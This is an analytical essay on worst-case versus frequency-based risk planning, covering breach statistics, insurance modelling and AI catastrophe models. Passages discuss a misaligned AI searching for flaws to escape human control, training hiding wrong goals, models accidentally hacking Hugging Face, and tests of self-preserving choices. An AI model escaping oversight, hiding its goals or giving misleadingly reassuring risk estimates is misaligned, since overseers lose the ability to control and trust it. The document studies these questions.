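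The arithmetic is right, but Garrabrant's argument supports alarm about AI only if dangerous plans also tend to be unusually effective. The effect in the table is so strong because the rare property is being a large number, which is exactly what the search selects for. If 0.003% of the plans available to an AI system were dangerous, but those plans scored no better than safe ones on whatever the system is trying to maximise, the best of a million plans would still have only a 0.003% chance of being dangerous. Many worst-case planners believe that dangerous plans do tend to be more effective, because money, computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any goal. That may well be true, but it doesn't follow from the statistics.

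### The argument about AI, premise by premise

The case for expecting an AI catastrophe combines these ideas about search with claims about the goals and capabilities of future systems. The table separates the empirical claims from the rest.

| Premise | What kind of claim it is |
|---|---|
| 1. Developers will build AI systems that are better than people at finding ways around defences. | Empirical |
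| 2. At least one of these systems will be misaligned. | Empirical |
| 3. Escaping human control would help that system reach its goals, so it will search for failures in the controls. | Partly conceptual, but whether the system would actually search is empirical |
| 4. A thorough search will find flaws that ordinary use almost never triggers. | Mathematical, provided that such flaws exist and the search favours them, which is empirical |
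| 5. Exploiting one of these flaws would be enough to disempower humanity permanently. | Empirical |

If all five premises hold, typical behaviour is the wrong evidence for judging such a system. A million harmless actions would show how it behaves when it hasn't found a way out, but the danger lies in the one time it does. Breach statistics would have the same defect because they describe the usual attacker.

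There is already substantial evidence that AI systems can get through real defences. In July 2026, OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). OpenAI later said that it could have reacted sooner. Because the break-in was accidental, it is much weaker evidence that a system would deliberately try to escape human control.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes how a system might come to have the wrong goals. Developers train a neural network by adjusting it until it scores well on some measure. The resulting network may run its own search in pursuit of a goal that differs from that measure. The difference won't show during training as long as the goal and the measure favor the same actions. This explains how misalignment could arise,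 but not how often it would. It also doesn't imply that the training process is an adversary, even if the system it produces is one.

The premise that a single success could disempower humanity has the least direct evidence. *High-level hopes for AI alignment* describes a real and large risk that AI systems will aim to defeat all of humanity and succeed, but rejects the view that people are doomed if advanced AI arrives before anyone knows how to align it. *Security Mindset* is more pessimistic and treats total annihilation as the default result of an unaligned superintelligence. Its writer admits to having no exact chain of events in mind, only an intuition from 20 years of watching how software fails.

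That experience is much stronger evidence that complex systems contain hidden flaws than that one of those flaws would be fatal. The essay itself mentions TJX, an American retailer that suffered one of the largest data breaches in history and paid millions of dollars in fines. Its share price soon recovered. To conclude that a flaw could cause human extinction, worst-case planners need a separate argument that humanity would have to succeed on its "first critical try".

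People who plan against the worst case don't need to be sure of every premise. Someone who gave each of the five premises an even chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would put the probability of catastrophe at 0.5^5, or about 3%. That is far more than most people would accept for a risk to all of humanity. With a 1 in 10 chance for each premise, the probability would be 1 in 100,000. The evidence for each premise matters a great deal, because the structure of the argument doesn't settle which estimate is closer.

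### What cryptographers assume about attackers

Cryptography is the best working precedent for planning against attackers nobody has seen. Designers of modern ciphers normally assume that the attacker knows everything about the cipher except the secret key and has far more computing power than any known criminal. A 128-bit key, for instance, has 2^128 possible values, so a machine that tried a trillion per second would need about 10^19 years to try them all.

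Cipher designers imagine a powerful attacker with limited computing power, since unlimited power would break almost any cipher in everyday use. They state how much power they are assuming and test their work against that. Because they set this limit, Schneier's complaint that worst-case thinking can justify anything does not apply to them.

The same attitude led to post-quantum cryptography, which NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* describes as a family of algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. The NSA, the American agency that makes and breaks codes, wants protection in place before a sufficiently powerful quantum computer exists. On 2 December 2026, it warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once they can. If someone copies an encrypted document in December 2026 that has to stay secret for ten years, any decryption method invented before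 December 2036 could expose it. By the time the damage appeared in breach statistics, it would be too late to encrypt the document differently.

AI gave the NSA a further reason for urgency. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that researchers using Claude Mythos Preview had significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. They also found a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used symmetric (shared-key) cipher. Neither result affected any system in use.

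The next discoveries did concern cryptography in use. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that each company had independently discovered weaknesses in cryptographic methods that internet security relies on, while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, not in anyone's software, so they were there from the start. The companies see no immediate danger to the public, and the post-quantum standards published by NIST are unaffected. Even so, both companies now plan to switch their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027 instead of several years later, and to finish critical systems earlier. They are keeping their methods secret.

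The US government had taken the same position three days before. In a joint statement with CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director, the NSA said the advances were not an "immediate and widespread threat" but still called for rapid upgrades. In separate advice, it told operators of the most sensitive government networks to accelerate their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and four other companies backed the government's guidance in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Geller (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that outside experts gave businesses similar advice, although they saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

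CISA also runs the best-known frequency-weighted policy, a catalogue that covers only flaws already under attack. Yet none of these statements reports an attack that used the new weaknesses. The agency apparently sees no conflict between using observed attacks to decide what to patch this week and preparing for unseen ones when it decides which mathematics everything should rely on.

There is good reason to treat the two decisions differently, because an organisation can change its patching priorities next week, but the NSA points out that some devices have built-in signature algorithms that are difficult or impossible to replace after purchase. It wants buyers to deal with those devices early and to choose equipment with enough memory and processing power to run future algorithms. Otto (2026) concludes in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the ability to change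 algorithms matters more than faith in any one of them. HAWK illustrates this well, since it was one of the new designs.

The weaknesses had always existed. Years of ordinary use had not made them public, but two companies with stronger tools found them separately. This is direct evidence against assuming that future AI will face the same limits as past attackers. It is not evidence that an AI system would look for such weaknesses for its own purposes, because in this case researchers were testing what the models could do.

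Cryptographers do rely on a record of past attacks, but these are attempts by skilled people trying their hardest, which is very different from a count of what criminals happened to do. The joint statement defends the research on the grounds that "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". Such a record is only as good as the people trying, and the December discoveries suggest that human experts had not been good enough. Testing a highly capable AI system in the same way will require testers who can find its dangerous behaviour before it finds the gaps in their controls.

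The companies could also switch to standards that NIST had already published, which were based on different mathematics, and they could evidently bear the cost of adopting them. Nobody has an equivalent replacement for an AI system that might be misaligned. Developers can delay it or restrict what it does, but either option gives up some of its benefits. Worst-case reasoning can identify the outcome to avoid, but a government or company deciding how much to give up also needs some estimate of how likely that outcome is and how large the loss would be.

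## The case for modelling rare, severe losses

Actuaries, who calculate risks for insurers, routinely estimate how often losses larger than any on record will happen. Like the supporters of frequency-weighted security, they start from past losses, but they fit a curve to the largest ones and extrapolate from it instead of relying on the average.

Insurers already model rare, severe losses from floods and earthquakes. For cyber attacks, the case for doing so depends on how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. There are no past losses from AI catastrophe to fit a model to, so modellers need another basis for their estimates.

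### Why an average may never settle

The simplest curve for large losses is the Pareto distribution:

P(X > x) = (m / x)^a

X is the loss from one event, m is the smallest loss the curve covers, and a is the tail exponent. If m is $1 million and a is 0.7, the chance that an event costs more than $10 million is (1/10)^0.7, or about 20%. For $100 million it is about 4%, and for $1 billion about 0.8%. A loss ten times larger is only about five times rarer, so large losses add more to the average than small ones. If a is 1.5, a loss ten times larger is about 32 times rarer, so losses add less to the average as they get larger.

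| Size of loss | Added to the average if a = 1.5 | Added to the average if a = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million to $10 million | $2.1 million | $2.3 million |
| $10 million to $100 million | $0.65 million | $4.6 million |
| $100 million to $1 billion | $0.21 million | $9.2 million |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | $0.06 million | $18 million |
| Everything larger | $0.03 million | No limit |
| Average loss | $3 million | Infinite |

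When a is exactly 1, every row adds the same amount, so the total is still infinite. The mean is finite only if a is above 1.

An infinite mean sounds absurd, since no event costs an infinite amount. Even with a = 0.7, half of all losses in this example are below $2.7 million. The practical meaning is that the average of the recorded losses keeps rising as more of them come in. Among n events, the largest will typically be around the size that one event in n exceeds:

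n × (m / x)^a = 1, so x = m × n^(1/a)

With a = 0.7, the largest of 100 losses is typically about $720 million, and the largest of 1,000 is about $19 billion, which is 10^(1/0.7), or about 27, times as big. The total grows at about the same rate because the biggest losses dominate it. Since that total is divided by only ten times as many events, the average loss is about 2.7 times higher. Collecting more data therefore tends to raise the estimated average instead of making it more precise.

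### What the breach records show

Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, fitted this Pareto curve to 956 incidents, mostly American, from 2000 to November 2008, measuring each by the number of identities it exposed. The curve fitted well above about 70,000 identities, with an exponent of 0.7 ± 0.1. A curve with an extra parameter fitted no better in that range. The pattern was the same before and after July 2006, when a steep rise in the number of incidents levelled off, and across companies, universities, government agencies and medical institutions.

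If no upper limit applies, an exponent of 0.7 makes the total number of stolen identities grow roughly as time to the power 1.4. Twice as many years would bring more than two and a half times as many stolen identities, even if attackers struck at a constant rate and never improved. The internet would therefore seem to be getting more dangerous only because the period of observation was longer.

The proposed explanation is that the size of a breach depends mainly on how many records the organisation holds. Organisations vary enormously in size, and the largest hold far more records than the rest. Maillart and Sornette infer that an intruder, once inside, needs about the same effort to take a large number of records as a small one.

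The largest incident in that dataset was the hack of the retailer TJX, which involved more than 90 million identities. Yahoo's 2013 breach eventually turned out to involve nearly 3 billion accounts, about 32 times as many.

Later studies found even heavier tails. Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015), in *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, merged two databases and studied the 619 breaches of more than 50,000 records between January 2007 and April 2015. These breaches made up less than a tenth of incidents but accounted for over 99% of the stolen records. Their rate held steady at about 76 a year, while the tail exponent fell from 0.57 to 0.37.

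Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette (2019), in *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond*, traced the change to hacking. Among American breaches, the exponent for hacks fell from 0.6–0.7 before 2007 to 0.3–0.4 after 2015. Hacks of more than a million records became about 19% more frequent each year. Lost laptops and accidental disclosures showed no such trend.

The 2019 study also shows how little a good fit may narrow down a forecast. For the last six months of 2018, its model gave a median of 0.5 billion records stolen by hackers in the United States, with a 5% chance of more than 7 billion. That would have roughly doubled the historical total in half a year. (The outcome was supposedly close to the median, but the study gives it as 4.5 billion, which is nine times the median. Perhaps this is a misprint for 0.45.)

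Insurers pay for financial losses, though, rather than for the number of records stolen. *Time dynamics of cyber risk* (Eling, Ibragimov and Ning, 2023) uses three databases, two of which include financial losses. In the larger of these two, the median loss from a malicious incident was $150,000 and the mean was $17.8 million, over a hundred times more. Most of the paper's estimates of the tail exponent were below 1, which implies an infinite mean. For records stolen in malicious breaches, the estimate from one database was 0.43, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.38 to 0.48.

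The evidence is weaker for financial losses. The main estimates for malicious incidents were 0.90 and 0.97, and both intervals include 1. These estimates rest on only 87 and 67 large losses, because few companies disclose what a breach cost them. It is reasonable to infer that the mean loss is infinite, but it could be finite.

Eling and colleagues found no general shift towards larger losses. Malicious incidents had become exponentially more frequent over two decades, but many of the additional ones were small. They had to correct for late reporting to see this growth. One database added incidents an average of 836 days after the first public notice, so recent years always appeared to have fewer incidents than they did.

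### A rival curve

Some researchers doubt that the tail follows a Pareto curve. Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, studied 2,253 American breaches from 2005 to 2015, including the small ones that tail studies leave out. They tested more than 20 distributions, and only the log-normal was compatible with the full set. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the breach size follows a bell curve, can have a very long tail, but its mean is always finite.

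The Pareto and log-normal curves look much alike for breaches of ordinary size but diverge for the largest ones. Under a Pareto curve with an exponent of 0.7, every tenfold increase in size makes a breach five times rarer. Under the log-normal curve that Edwards and colleagues fitted to malicious breaches, a breach of 10 million records is about six times rarer than one of a million, but a breach of a billion is about 14 times rarer than one of 100 million, and the ratio keeps rising. Edwards and colleagues consider Maillart and Sornette's power law indistinguishable from the tail of their own curve. Wheatley and colleagues couldn't separate the Pareto and log-normal curves in their 2019 study either, once they had given the Pareto curve an upper limit.

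The log-normal and Pareto curves diverge where there is least data. In September 2015, Edwards and colleagues put the chance of a breach of at least 80 million records within three years at 25.7%. With their log-normal figures for malicious breaches, the chance of a breach of 3 billion records works out at about 0.3%. A Pareto tail with an exponent of 0.7, combined with the American rate of large breaches, gives between 6% and 7%, more than 20 times as high. In 2017, within those three years, reports put the Yahoo breach at nearly 3 billion accounts. One event can't settle which curve is right, but this one seems to count against the log-normal.

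Edwards and colleagues are more convincing about trends. Using their model, they found no increase in the size or frequency of breaches over ten years. A security company had reported that the number of exposed records rose by 493% in a single year, or 282% after correcting one case. But in simulations where the underlying danger stayed constant, 17.6% of year-to-year comparisons still showed a rise of 282% or more. Because heavy tails can produce such jumps by chance, a modeller who believes in them should be slower than most people to conclude from one terrible year that the danger has grown.

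They also conclude that policymakers might do better to reduce the small breaches that are almost certain to happen than to concentrate on rare, enormous ones. Supporters of frequency weighting would welcome this conclusion.

### Does it help that real losses have a limit?

An obvious objection to infinite means is that real losses have a limit. Nobody can steal more records than exist, and a disaster can't destroy more wealth than there is. Any such limit makes the mean finite, whatever the exponent.

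This is correct, but it is less helpful than it sounds. Take the earlier example again, with a minimum loss of $1 million and an exponent of 0.7. If no loss can exceed $1 billion, the average is about $16 million. With a limit of $100 billion it is about $71 million. If the limit is $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output, the average is about $580 million. The typical loss is almost identical in all three cases. So the average depends heavily on the ceiling, about which ordinary claims contain very little information. (The economist Martin Weitzman's "dismal theorem" pushes a related difficulty to its extreme.)

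In their earlier study, Wheatley and colleagues estimated the ceiling on breach size with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest observations in a sample. The biggest breaches seemed to cluster below a maximum of about 200 million records, which they expected to grow by half within five years. They also warned that the limit might not hold, since Facebook alone had data on 1.4 billion people.

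The warning was justified, because the Yahoo breach, about 15 times larger than the estimated maximum, had already happened but was not yet in the data. A maximum inferred from past losses may only be the largest loss noticed and reported so far. A physical limit, such as the number of records a company holds, is much safer to rely on.

### What insurers do when claims data run out

Insurers normally manage uncertain losses by pooling them, but this can fail when losses have heavy tails. Suppose an insurer swaps one whole risk for a tenth of each of ten similar, independent risks. The swap cuts the chance of a very large loss to about a third if the tail exponent is 1.5, but doubles it if the exponent is 0.7. The insurer is now exposed to ten times as many possible giant losses, and a tenth of one may still be enough to ruin it.

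In what economists call the non-diversification trap, insurers stay out of a market even though together they have enough capital to serve it. *Aggregate Cyber-Risk Management in the IoT Age* (2021) argued that researchers had established how heavy the tails of cyber losses were but had not yet given insurers a proven way to tell which cyber risks were worth pooling.

Insurers cap their payouts, at less than $1 million for most cyber policies according to Eling and colleagues. The cap gives every claim a finite mean and makes pooling work again. Ordinary property and liability policies typically exclude cyber losses. These measures protect the insurer, but someone else must bear the rest of the loss. Eling and colleagues cite an estimate that insurance covers less than a tenth of cyber losses, and suggest that governments could support insurers against the most extreme ones.

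A limit on each policy is also not enough if many customers claim at once. Consider an insurer with 10,000 policies, each capped at $1 million. If 2% of customers claim in a normal year and each loses the median $150,000, the insurer pays $30 million. If half of the customers use the same cloud provider and an attack on it causes each of them to claim the full amount, the insurer pays $5 billion, about 167 times as much. Thirty years of normal claims might contain no sign of this danger, but the insurer could discover it quickly by asking customers which cloud provider they use.

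For this reason, insurers supplement their claims history with disaster scenarios. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, published estimates in 2017 for an attack on a cloud provider and for a flaw in widely used software. The 2019 study by Wheatley and colleagues recommends going further and building the kind of model that insurers use for hurricanes, with separate estimates of:

- exposure, such as how many records a company holds and where;
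- hazard, meaning how often different attacks occur;
- vulnerability, meaning how likely an attack is to succeed and how much it would expose;
- damage, the number of records actually taken;
- loss, the resulting cost.

If a company deletes half of its customer records, a modeller can change the exposure figure immediately instead of waiting years for the deletion to affect claims. Wheatley and colleagues also want companies to report near misses, as nuclear operators do. A table of losses would not show how close the Fukushima Daini nuclear plant came to a complete blackout in 2011. The tsunami that struck the neighbouring Fukushima Daiichi plant also hit Daini, which avoided a complete blackout because one external power line happened to survive.

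The American terrorism insurance programme gave insurers a very specific scenario, in which a car bomb with 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium explodes at a particular corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. It told them how strong the wind was and how far the caesium would spread, then asked what they would have to pay for damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers. An insurer can work this out from its list of customers in the area, even though nothing similar has ever happened. The result is an estimate of the size of the loss only, not of how likely such a bomb is.

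### Why large breaches have cost less than the models suggest

Insurers had imagined cyber attacks costing more than 1% of a region's economic output. Sceptics can point out that none had occurred as of 2019, according to Wheatley and colleagues, who described the frequency of such attacks as deeply uncertain.

The cost per stolen record seems to be much lower in very large breaches, which is a better argument than the absence of disaster. In breaches of up to 100,000 records, the average was about $148 per record, while press reports suggest only $1 to $5 in breaches of more than 50 million. The Yahoo breach would have cost about $440 billion at the higher rate, but between $3 billion and $15 billion at the lower rates. Criminals can't exploit billions of records quickly, and everyone hears about a huge breach, so victims have time to change their passwords and cancel their cards.

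If cost rises as the number of records to the power c, a tail exponent of a for records becomes a / c for cost, so the tail for cost is lighter when c is below 1. Wheatley and colleagues mention two estimates of c, 0.76 for moderate breaches and 0.3 from data that included larger ones. An exponent of 0.4 for records would become about 0.5 for cost under the first estimate and 1.3 under the second. Because the mean is infinite when the exponent is 1 or less, the choice of estimate determines whether the mean cost is infinite.

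The same study's rough totals support the frequency-weighted position. It put the annual American cost of breaches below 100,000 records at $42 billion, compared with $10 billion for larger ones. These are mostly costs to companies, and nobody has a good estimate of the full cost to society. For stolen personal data, then, ordinary incidents may well deserve most of the attention. The modellers' case is stronger for events that break many systems at once, because remedies such as cancelling a credit card would not help.

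AI losses may not behave like either kind. A Pareto curve fitted to past thefts can be extended to a larger theft if the same process produces both. An AI system escaping human control would be a different process, so an exponent estimated from stolen passwords would not apply to it. Researchers have begun to use similar extreme-value methods to forecast how often AI models will show rare behaviours, but the risk also depends on how much harm each behaviour would cause.

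### Modelling AI catastrophe without a loss record

Analysts need a list of possible disasters before they can assign probabilities to them. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, think current work on AI risk stalls at this first step. Regulators assessing a new drug already know what liver damage looks like and mainly need to find out how often the drug causes it. With advanced AI, analysts may not have imagined the harm that matters most.

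They begin with a standard insurance model in which the total loss up to time t is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of disasters by that time and each Z is the loss from one of them. The formula is easy to use once somebody has supplied the average number of disasters and the average loss from each, but the second figure requires some idea of what a disaster would involve.

Carpenter and colleagues therefore sort possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has thought of. They want permanent teams to keep moving events out of the last group by writing detailed scenarios like that of the Atlanta bomb. Insurance underwriters would then estimate the probability and cost of each one, and decision-makers would combine the results. The process would repeat, with each side learning from the other.

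The writers and the underwriters should work independently. This seems wise, since someone who has spent a month making a catastrophe believable is badly placed to judge whether it is likely. Carpenter and colleagues also expect the process to calm some fears, because a vague danger may look implausible once someone has to spell out every step. This is less certain, because people often find a detailed story more convincing than a vague one, although each added detail can only make it less probable.

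Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate the chance of disasters that have not happened. They split an accident into smaller failures whose chances they can estimate, then combine those chances. A fault tree works backwards from the accident to the failures that could cause it. For example, if a reactor overheats only when both its main pump and its backup pump fail, and their chances of failing are 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, the chance of overheating is 1 in 1,000, provided that the failures are independent. An event tree works forwards from the first failure through everything that might happen next. An American study of reactor safety introduced these methods on a large scale in 1975, when there was very little experience of reactor accidents.

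Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, review attempts to do the same for AI, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts. They concentrate on cyber attacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on some forms of loss of control. Developers also have a legal reason to want such models. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers of the most advanced models must use "state of the art" risk modelling, but the code does not define the term.

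One method, which Malcolm Murray and colleagues proposed in 2025, breaks each scenario into the number of attempts, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm from a success. Historical data provide a baseline without AI. Experts then use an AI model's performance on relevant tests to estimate how much it would change each number. Suppose criminals try a certain attack 20 times a year, succeed 5% of the time and cause $200 million of damage with each success. The expected loss is $200 million a year. If AI doubled both the number of attempts and the success rate, the expected loss would be $800 million a year.

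The experts are unsure about every number, so the method treats each one as a range. A computer repeats the calculation many times with values drawn from those ranges to produce a range of annual losses. The model also shows which step hinders attackers most, and therefore where a safeguard might help most.

Jackson and several colleagues proposed an alternative based on Bayesian networks, which are diagrams that record how the probability of one event depends on others. They aim to estimate whether an AI system has crossed a level of risk at which its developer should, for example, pause deployment. A Bayesian network can show that an attacker must get into a computer network before stealing anything from it. But the number of probabilities to estimate can grow exponentially as the diagram gets larger, and a standard Bayesian network can't include feedback loops, such as attackers and defenders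 repeatedly adapting to each other.

### Problems the modellers have not solved

Most current risk models treat their uncertain numbers as independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. An AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Suppose an attack has four steps, and experts think there is an even chance that a new AI model is highly capable. If it is, each step would succeed 90% of the time. Otherwise, each would succeed only 10% of the time.

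| How the calculation treats the four steps | Chance that the whole attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| As independent, each with an average chance of 50% | 0.5^4, or about 6% |
| As depending on the same capability | (0.9^4 + 0.1^4) ÷ 2, or about 33% |

The first calculation uses the correct average for every step and still gives a total more than five times too low. Modelling the connections between uncertain numbers properly takes a lot of work, because ten numbers have 45 possible pairs. Jackson and colleagues warn that adding detail can make a model less reliable when there is little data behind it.

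A model also covers only the scenarios its builders include. If there are 50 routes to a catastrophe and modellers have studied ten, the total risk from those ten is only a minimum. Workshop participants thought that many present methods produce lower bounds of this kind. An alarming minimum might justify precautions, but a low one cannot show that a system is safe. The gap in coverage is probably widest for loss of control, which has no historical cases to suggest which scenarios to model, whereas cybersecurity modellers can work from MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques.

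The estimates depend heavily on expert judgement. Few people understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons well enough to provide useful numbers, and collecting their opinions properly is slow and expensive. Some researchers have tried using language models as simulated experts. The models' answers can be consistent and plausible, but nobody has shown that they are accurate for AI risks. Asking AI systems how dangerous AI systems are is also somewhat circular, especially if a more capable system might have its own reasons to give a reassuring answer.

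Another difficulty is that most models describe one attack against one fixed set of defences, while attacks and defences both change from month to month. Workshop participants generally favoured updating a model whenever something important happened, such as the release of a much more capable AI system, instead of waiting for an annual review, but they doubted that the field had enough people and money to keep up.

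The most serious problem is that the results are hard to check. An insurer can compare a flood model with decades of floods, but the only complete test of an AI catastrophe model would be the event it is supposed to help prevent. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing the parts separately. For instance, researchers could give novice hackers access to an AI system, measure how much better they perform, and compare the result with the experts' predictions. This would test one number in the calculation, but not whether the calculation had left out the most dangerous route.

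They also recommend building several models on different assumptions, as climate scientists do. Two models' estimates of expected annual damage might differ by a factor of ten, yet both might predict that one safeguard would prevent more damage than another. This would help a developer decide which safeguard to pay for first, but not whether the remaining risk was low enough to release the system.

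## Does a record without catastrophe show that one is unlikely?

Supporters of frequency weighting can cite the absence of any AI catastrophe as evidence for their view, though it also leaves modellers without catastrophe data. Language models answer billions of requests a day, and so far none of the answers has led to a global disaster. This record is limited evidence that a disaster is unlikely, and we can use elementary statistics to estimate how strong that evidence is.

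### The rule of three

Suppose a system has the same unknown chance p of failing each time someone uses it. The chance of n uses without a failure is (1 − p)^n, so a long run without failures would be very unlikely if p were high. Statisticians often find the value of p at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time, and reject any higher value with 95% confidence.

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

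p ≈ 3 / n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. The result is called the rule of three.

| Clean record | Highest failure rate it leaves open | Failures at that rate in the next billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 uses | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 1 million uses | 3 in 1 million | 3,000 |
| 1 billion uses | 3 in 1 billion | 3 |

The rule of three gives an upper limit on the rate, not an estimate of it. After a million clean runs, the true rate may be zero, but we cannot tell from the runs alone whether it is zero or 3 in a million.

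The bottom row matters most for catastrophe, because even a record as long as the future it is meant to predict is compatible with about three failures in that future. Three failures in a billion is an excellent rate if each one exposes a single customer's data, but it is not good enough if one failure could kill everyone. By the same method, showing that a disaster has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year would take about 3,000 years without one.

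The rule also depends on three assumptions:

- The trials are independent, so each one adds new information. A million runs that repeat the same 1,000 prompts may say little about any other prompt. In the worst case they count as only 1,000 trials, and the limit rises to 3 in 1,000.
- Conditions stay the same, both during the record and afterwards.
- Somebody notices every failure.

### What engineers concluded about testing

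Aircraft engineers faced this arithmetic long before AI developers did. The usual requirement for critical equipment in airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 1 in 10 chance of such a failure over 30 years. That estimate covers only one critical system, and an aircraft has many.

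In the same year, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to confirm a requirement of this kind by testing, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a system had a 1 in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see it fail once. With 10,000 copies running side by side, they would still wait an average of 114 years.

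Butler and Finelli then looked for shortcuts, one of which is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on each input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% over six versions. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation standard, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

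Another shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, at least two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict, because programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases.

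Even a very long test might not expose this problem. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and an engineer who assumes the versions fail independently calculates that the whole system will fail about three times in 10 billion hours. If the versions really fail together once in 10 million hours, over 300 times as often, a hundred years of testing would still have about a 92% chance of finding no joint failure, and the engineer would take that result as confirmation of the calculation.

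Littlewood and Strigini approached the question as Bayesians, who start with a degree of belief and update it on the evidence. For an observer with no prior information about the failure rate, they found that

chance of surviving a further time t = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

where t₀ is the time the system has already run without failing. After 1,000 clean hours there is an even chance of another 1,000, but only a 1 in 11 chance of another 10,000. The same observer would be 95% sure that the hourly failure rate is below 3 / t₀, so the rule of three does not depend on which school of statistics one prefers.

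An observer can be more confident only by starting out more confident. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, someone wants to believe that a system will probably run for a million hours but can test it for only 1,000. They essentially have to believe it before the test begins. A simple design, or a small change to a trusted one, can be good grounds for that belief. A developer's past successes are weaker grounds. For an observer who starts from ignorance, n successes in n attempts give a probability of (n + 1) / (n + 2) that the next attempt will succeed. By that formula, an AI developer that had released ten models without disaster would have a 1 in 12 chance of disaster with the eleventh, if it was much like the others.

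None of this rules out very reliable software. American telephone switches reportedly met a target of no more than three minutes' downtime a year, at least until a large outage in January 1990. But it is hard to know beforehand which systems will be that reliable. The international safety standard IEC 61508 seems to reflect this difficulty. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, while recognising that such tests can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

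Faster computers have helped by letting engineers simulate enormous amounts of use. But in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at their earlier paper and thought its basic message still held. With more simulated tests, the main doubt becomes whether the simulation is faithful and whether the program that checks the results is correct. They also denied having set a fixed limit on what testing can prove, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. For requirements beyond the limit, they had originally suggested that society might accept a less demanding standard at first and openly treat the choice as a political one about acceptable risk.

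### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

Unlike most flight computers, a language model can give a different answer each time it receives the same query, so testers can measure how close it came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this measure the elicitation probability, the chance that an answer to a particular query shows the behaviour testers are worried about. If 3 of 10,000 answers to one query contain instructions for making a poison, the query's elicitation probability is 0.03%, and a test that took only one answer would almost certainly have missed them.

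Most of the danger usually comes from the few queries with the highest values, and a larger set of queries will probably include worse ones. Jones and colleagues forecast how much worse. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and find that the highest scores approximately follow a straight line:

log(1/n) = aψ + b

Here ψ is the score that only 1 query in n exceeds. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line to larger values of n. This method also applies extreme value theory.

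Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−6, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If the trend follows a straight line, the extrapolated exponent shrinks by another third each time the number of queries increases tenfold.

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
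| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | About 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | About 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | About 1 in 15 |

A tester who took one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly have reported a clean record.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on 100,000 generated queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of the queries and compared the forecasts with the results on up to 90,000 others. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts of the share of queries that would cross a set danger level were typically off by a factor of about 6 or 7, while the bell curve was off by a factor of 2,000 or more.

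They also tested whether different instructions from a business customer could lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions in multiple-choice questions. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by 5 percentage points on average. A developer most needs a forecast for questions where no instruction in the test had made the bad choice more likely than not, and for those questions the average error was 14 points.

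These are good results for events that had not occurred in testing, but the misses could be large. The average error for the worst query was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the forecasts outside the 72% must have been very wrong. Most of the experiments on dangerous substances also measured the probability of one particular sentence or keyword, because collecting enough full answers was impractical. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue to billions of queries, but they never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test, and nobody has checked whether it holds further out.

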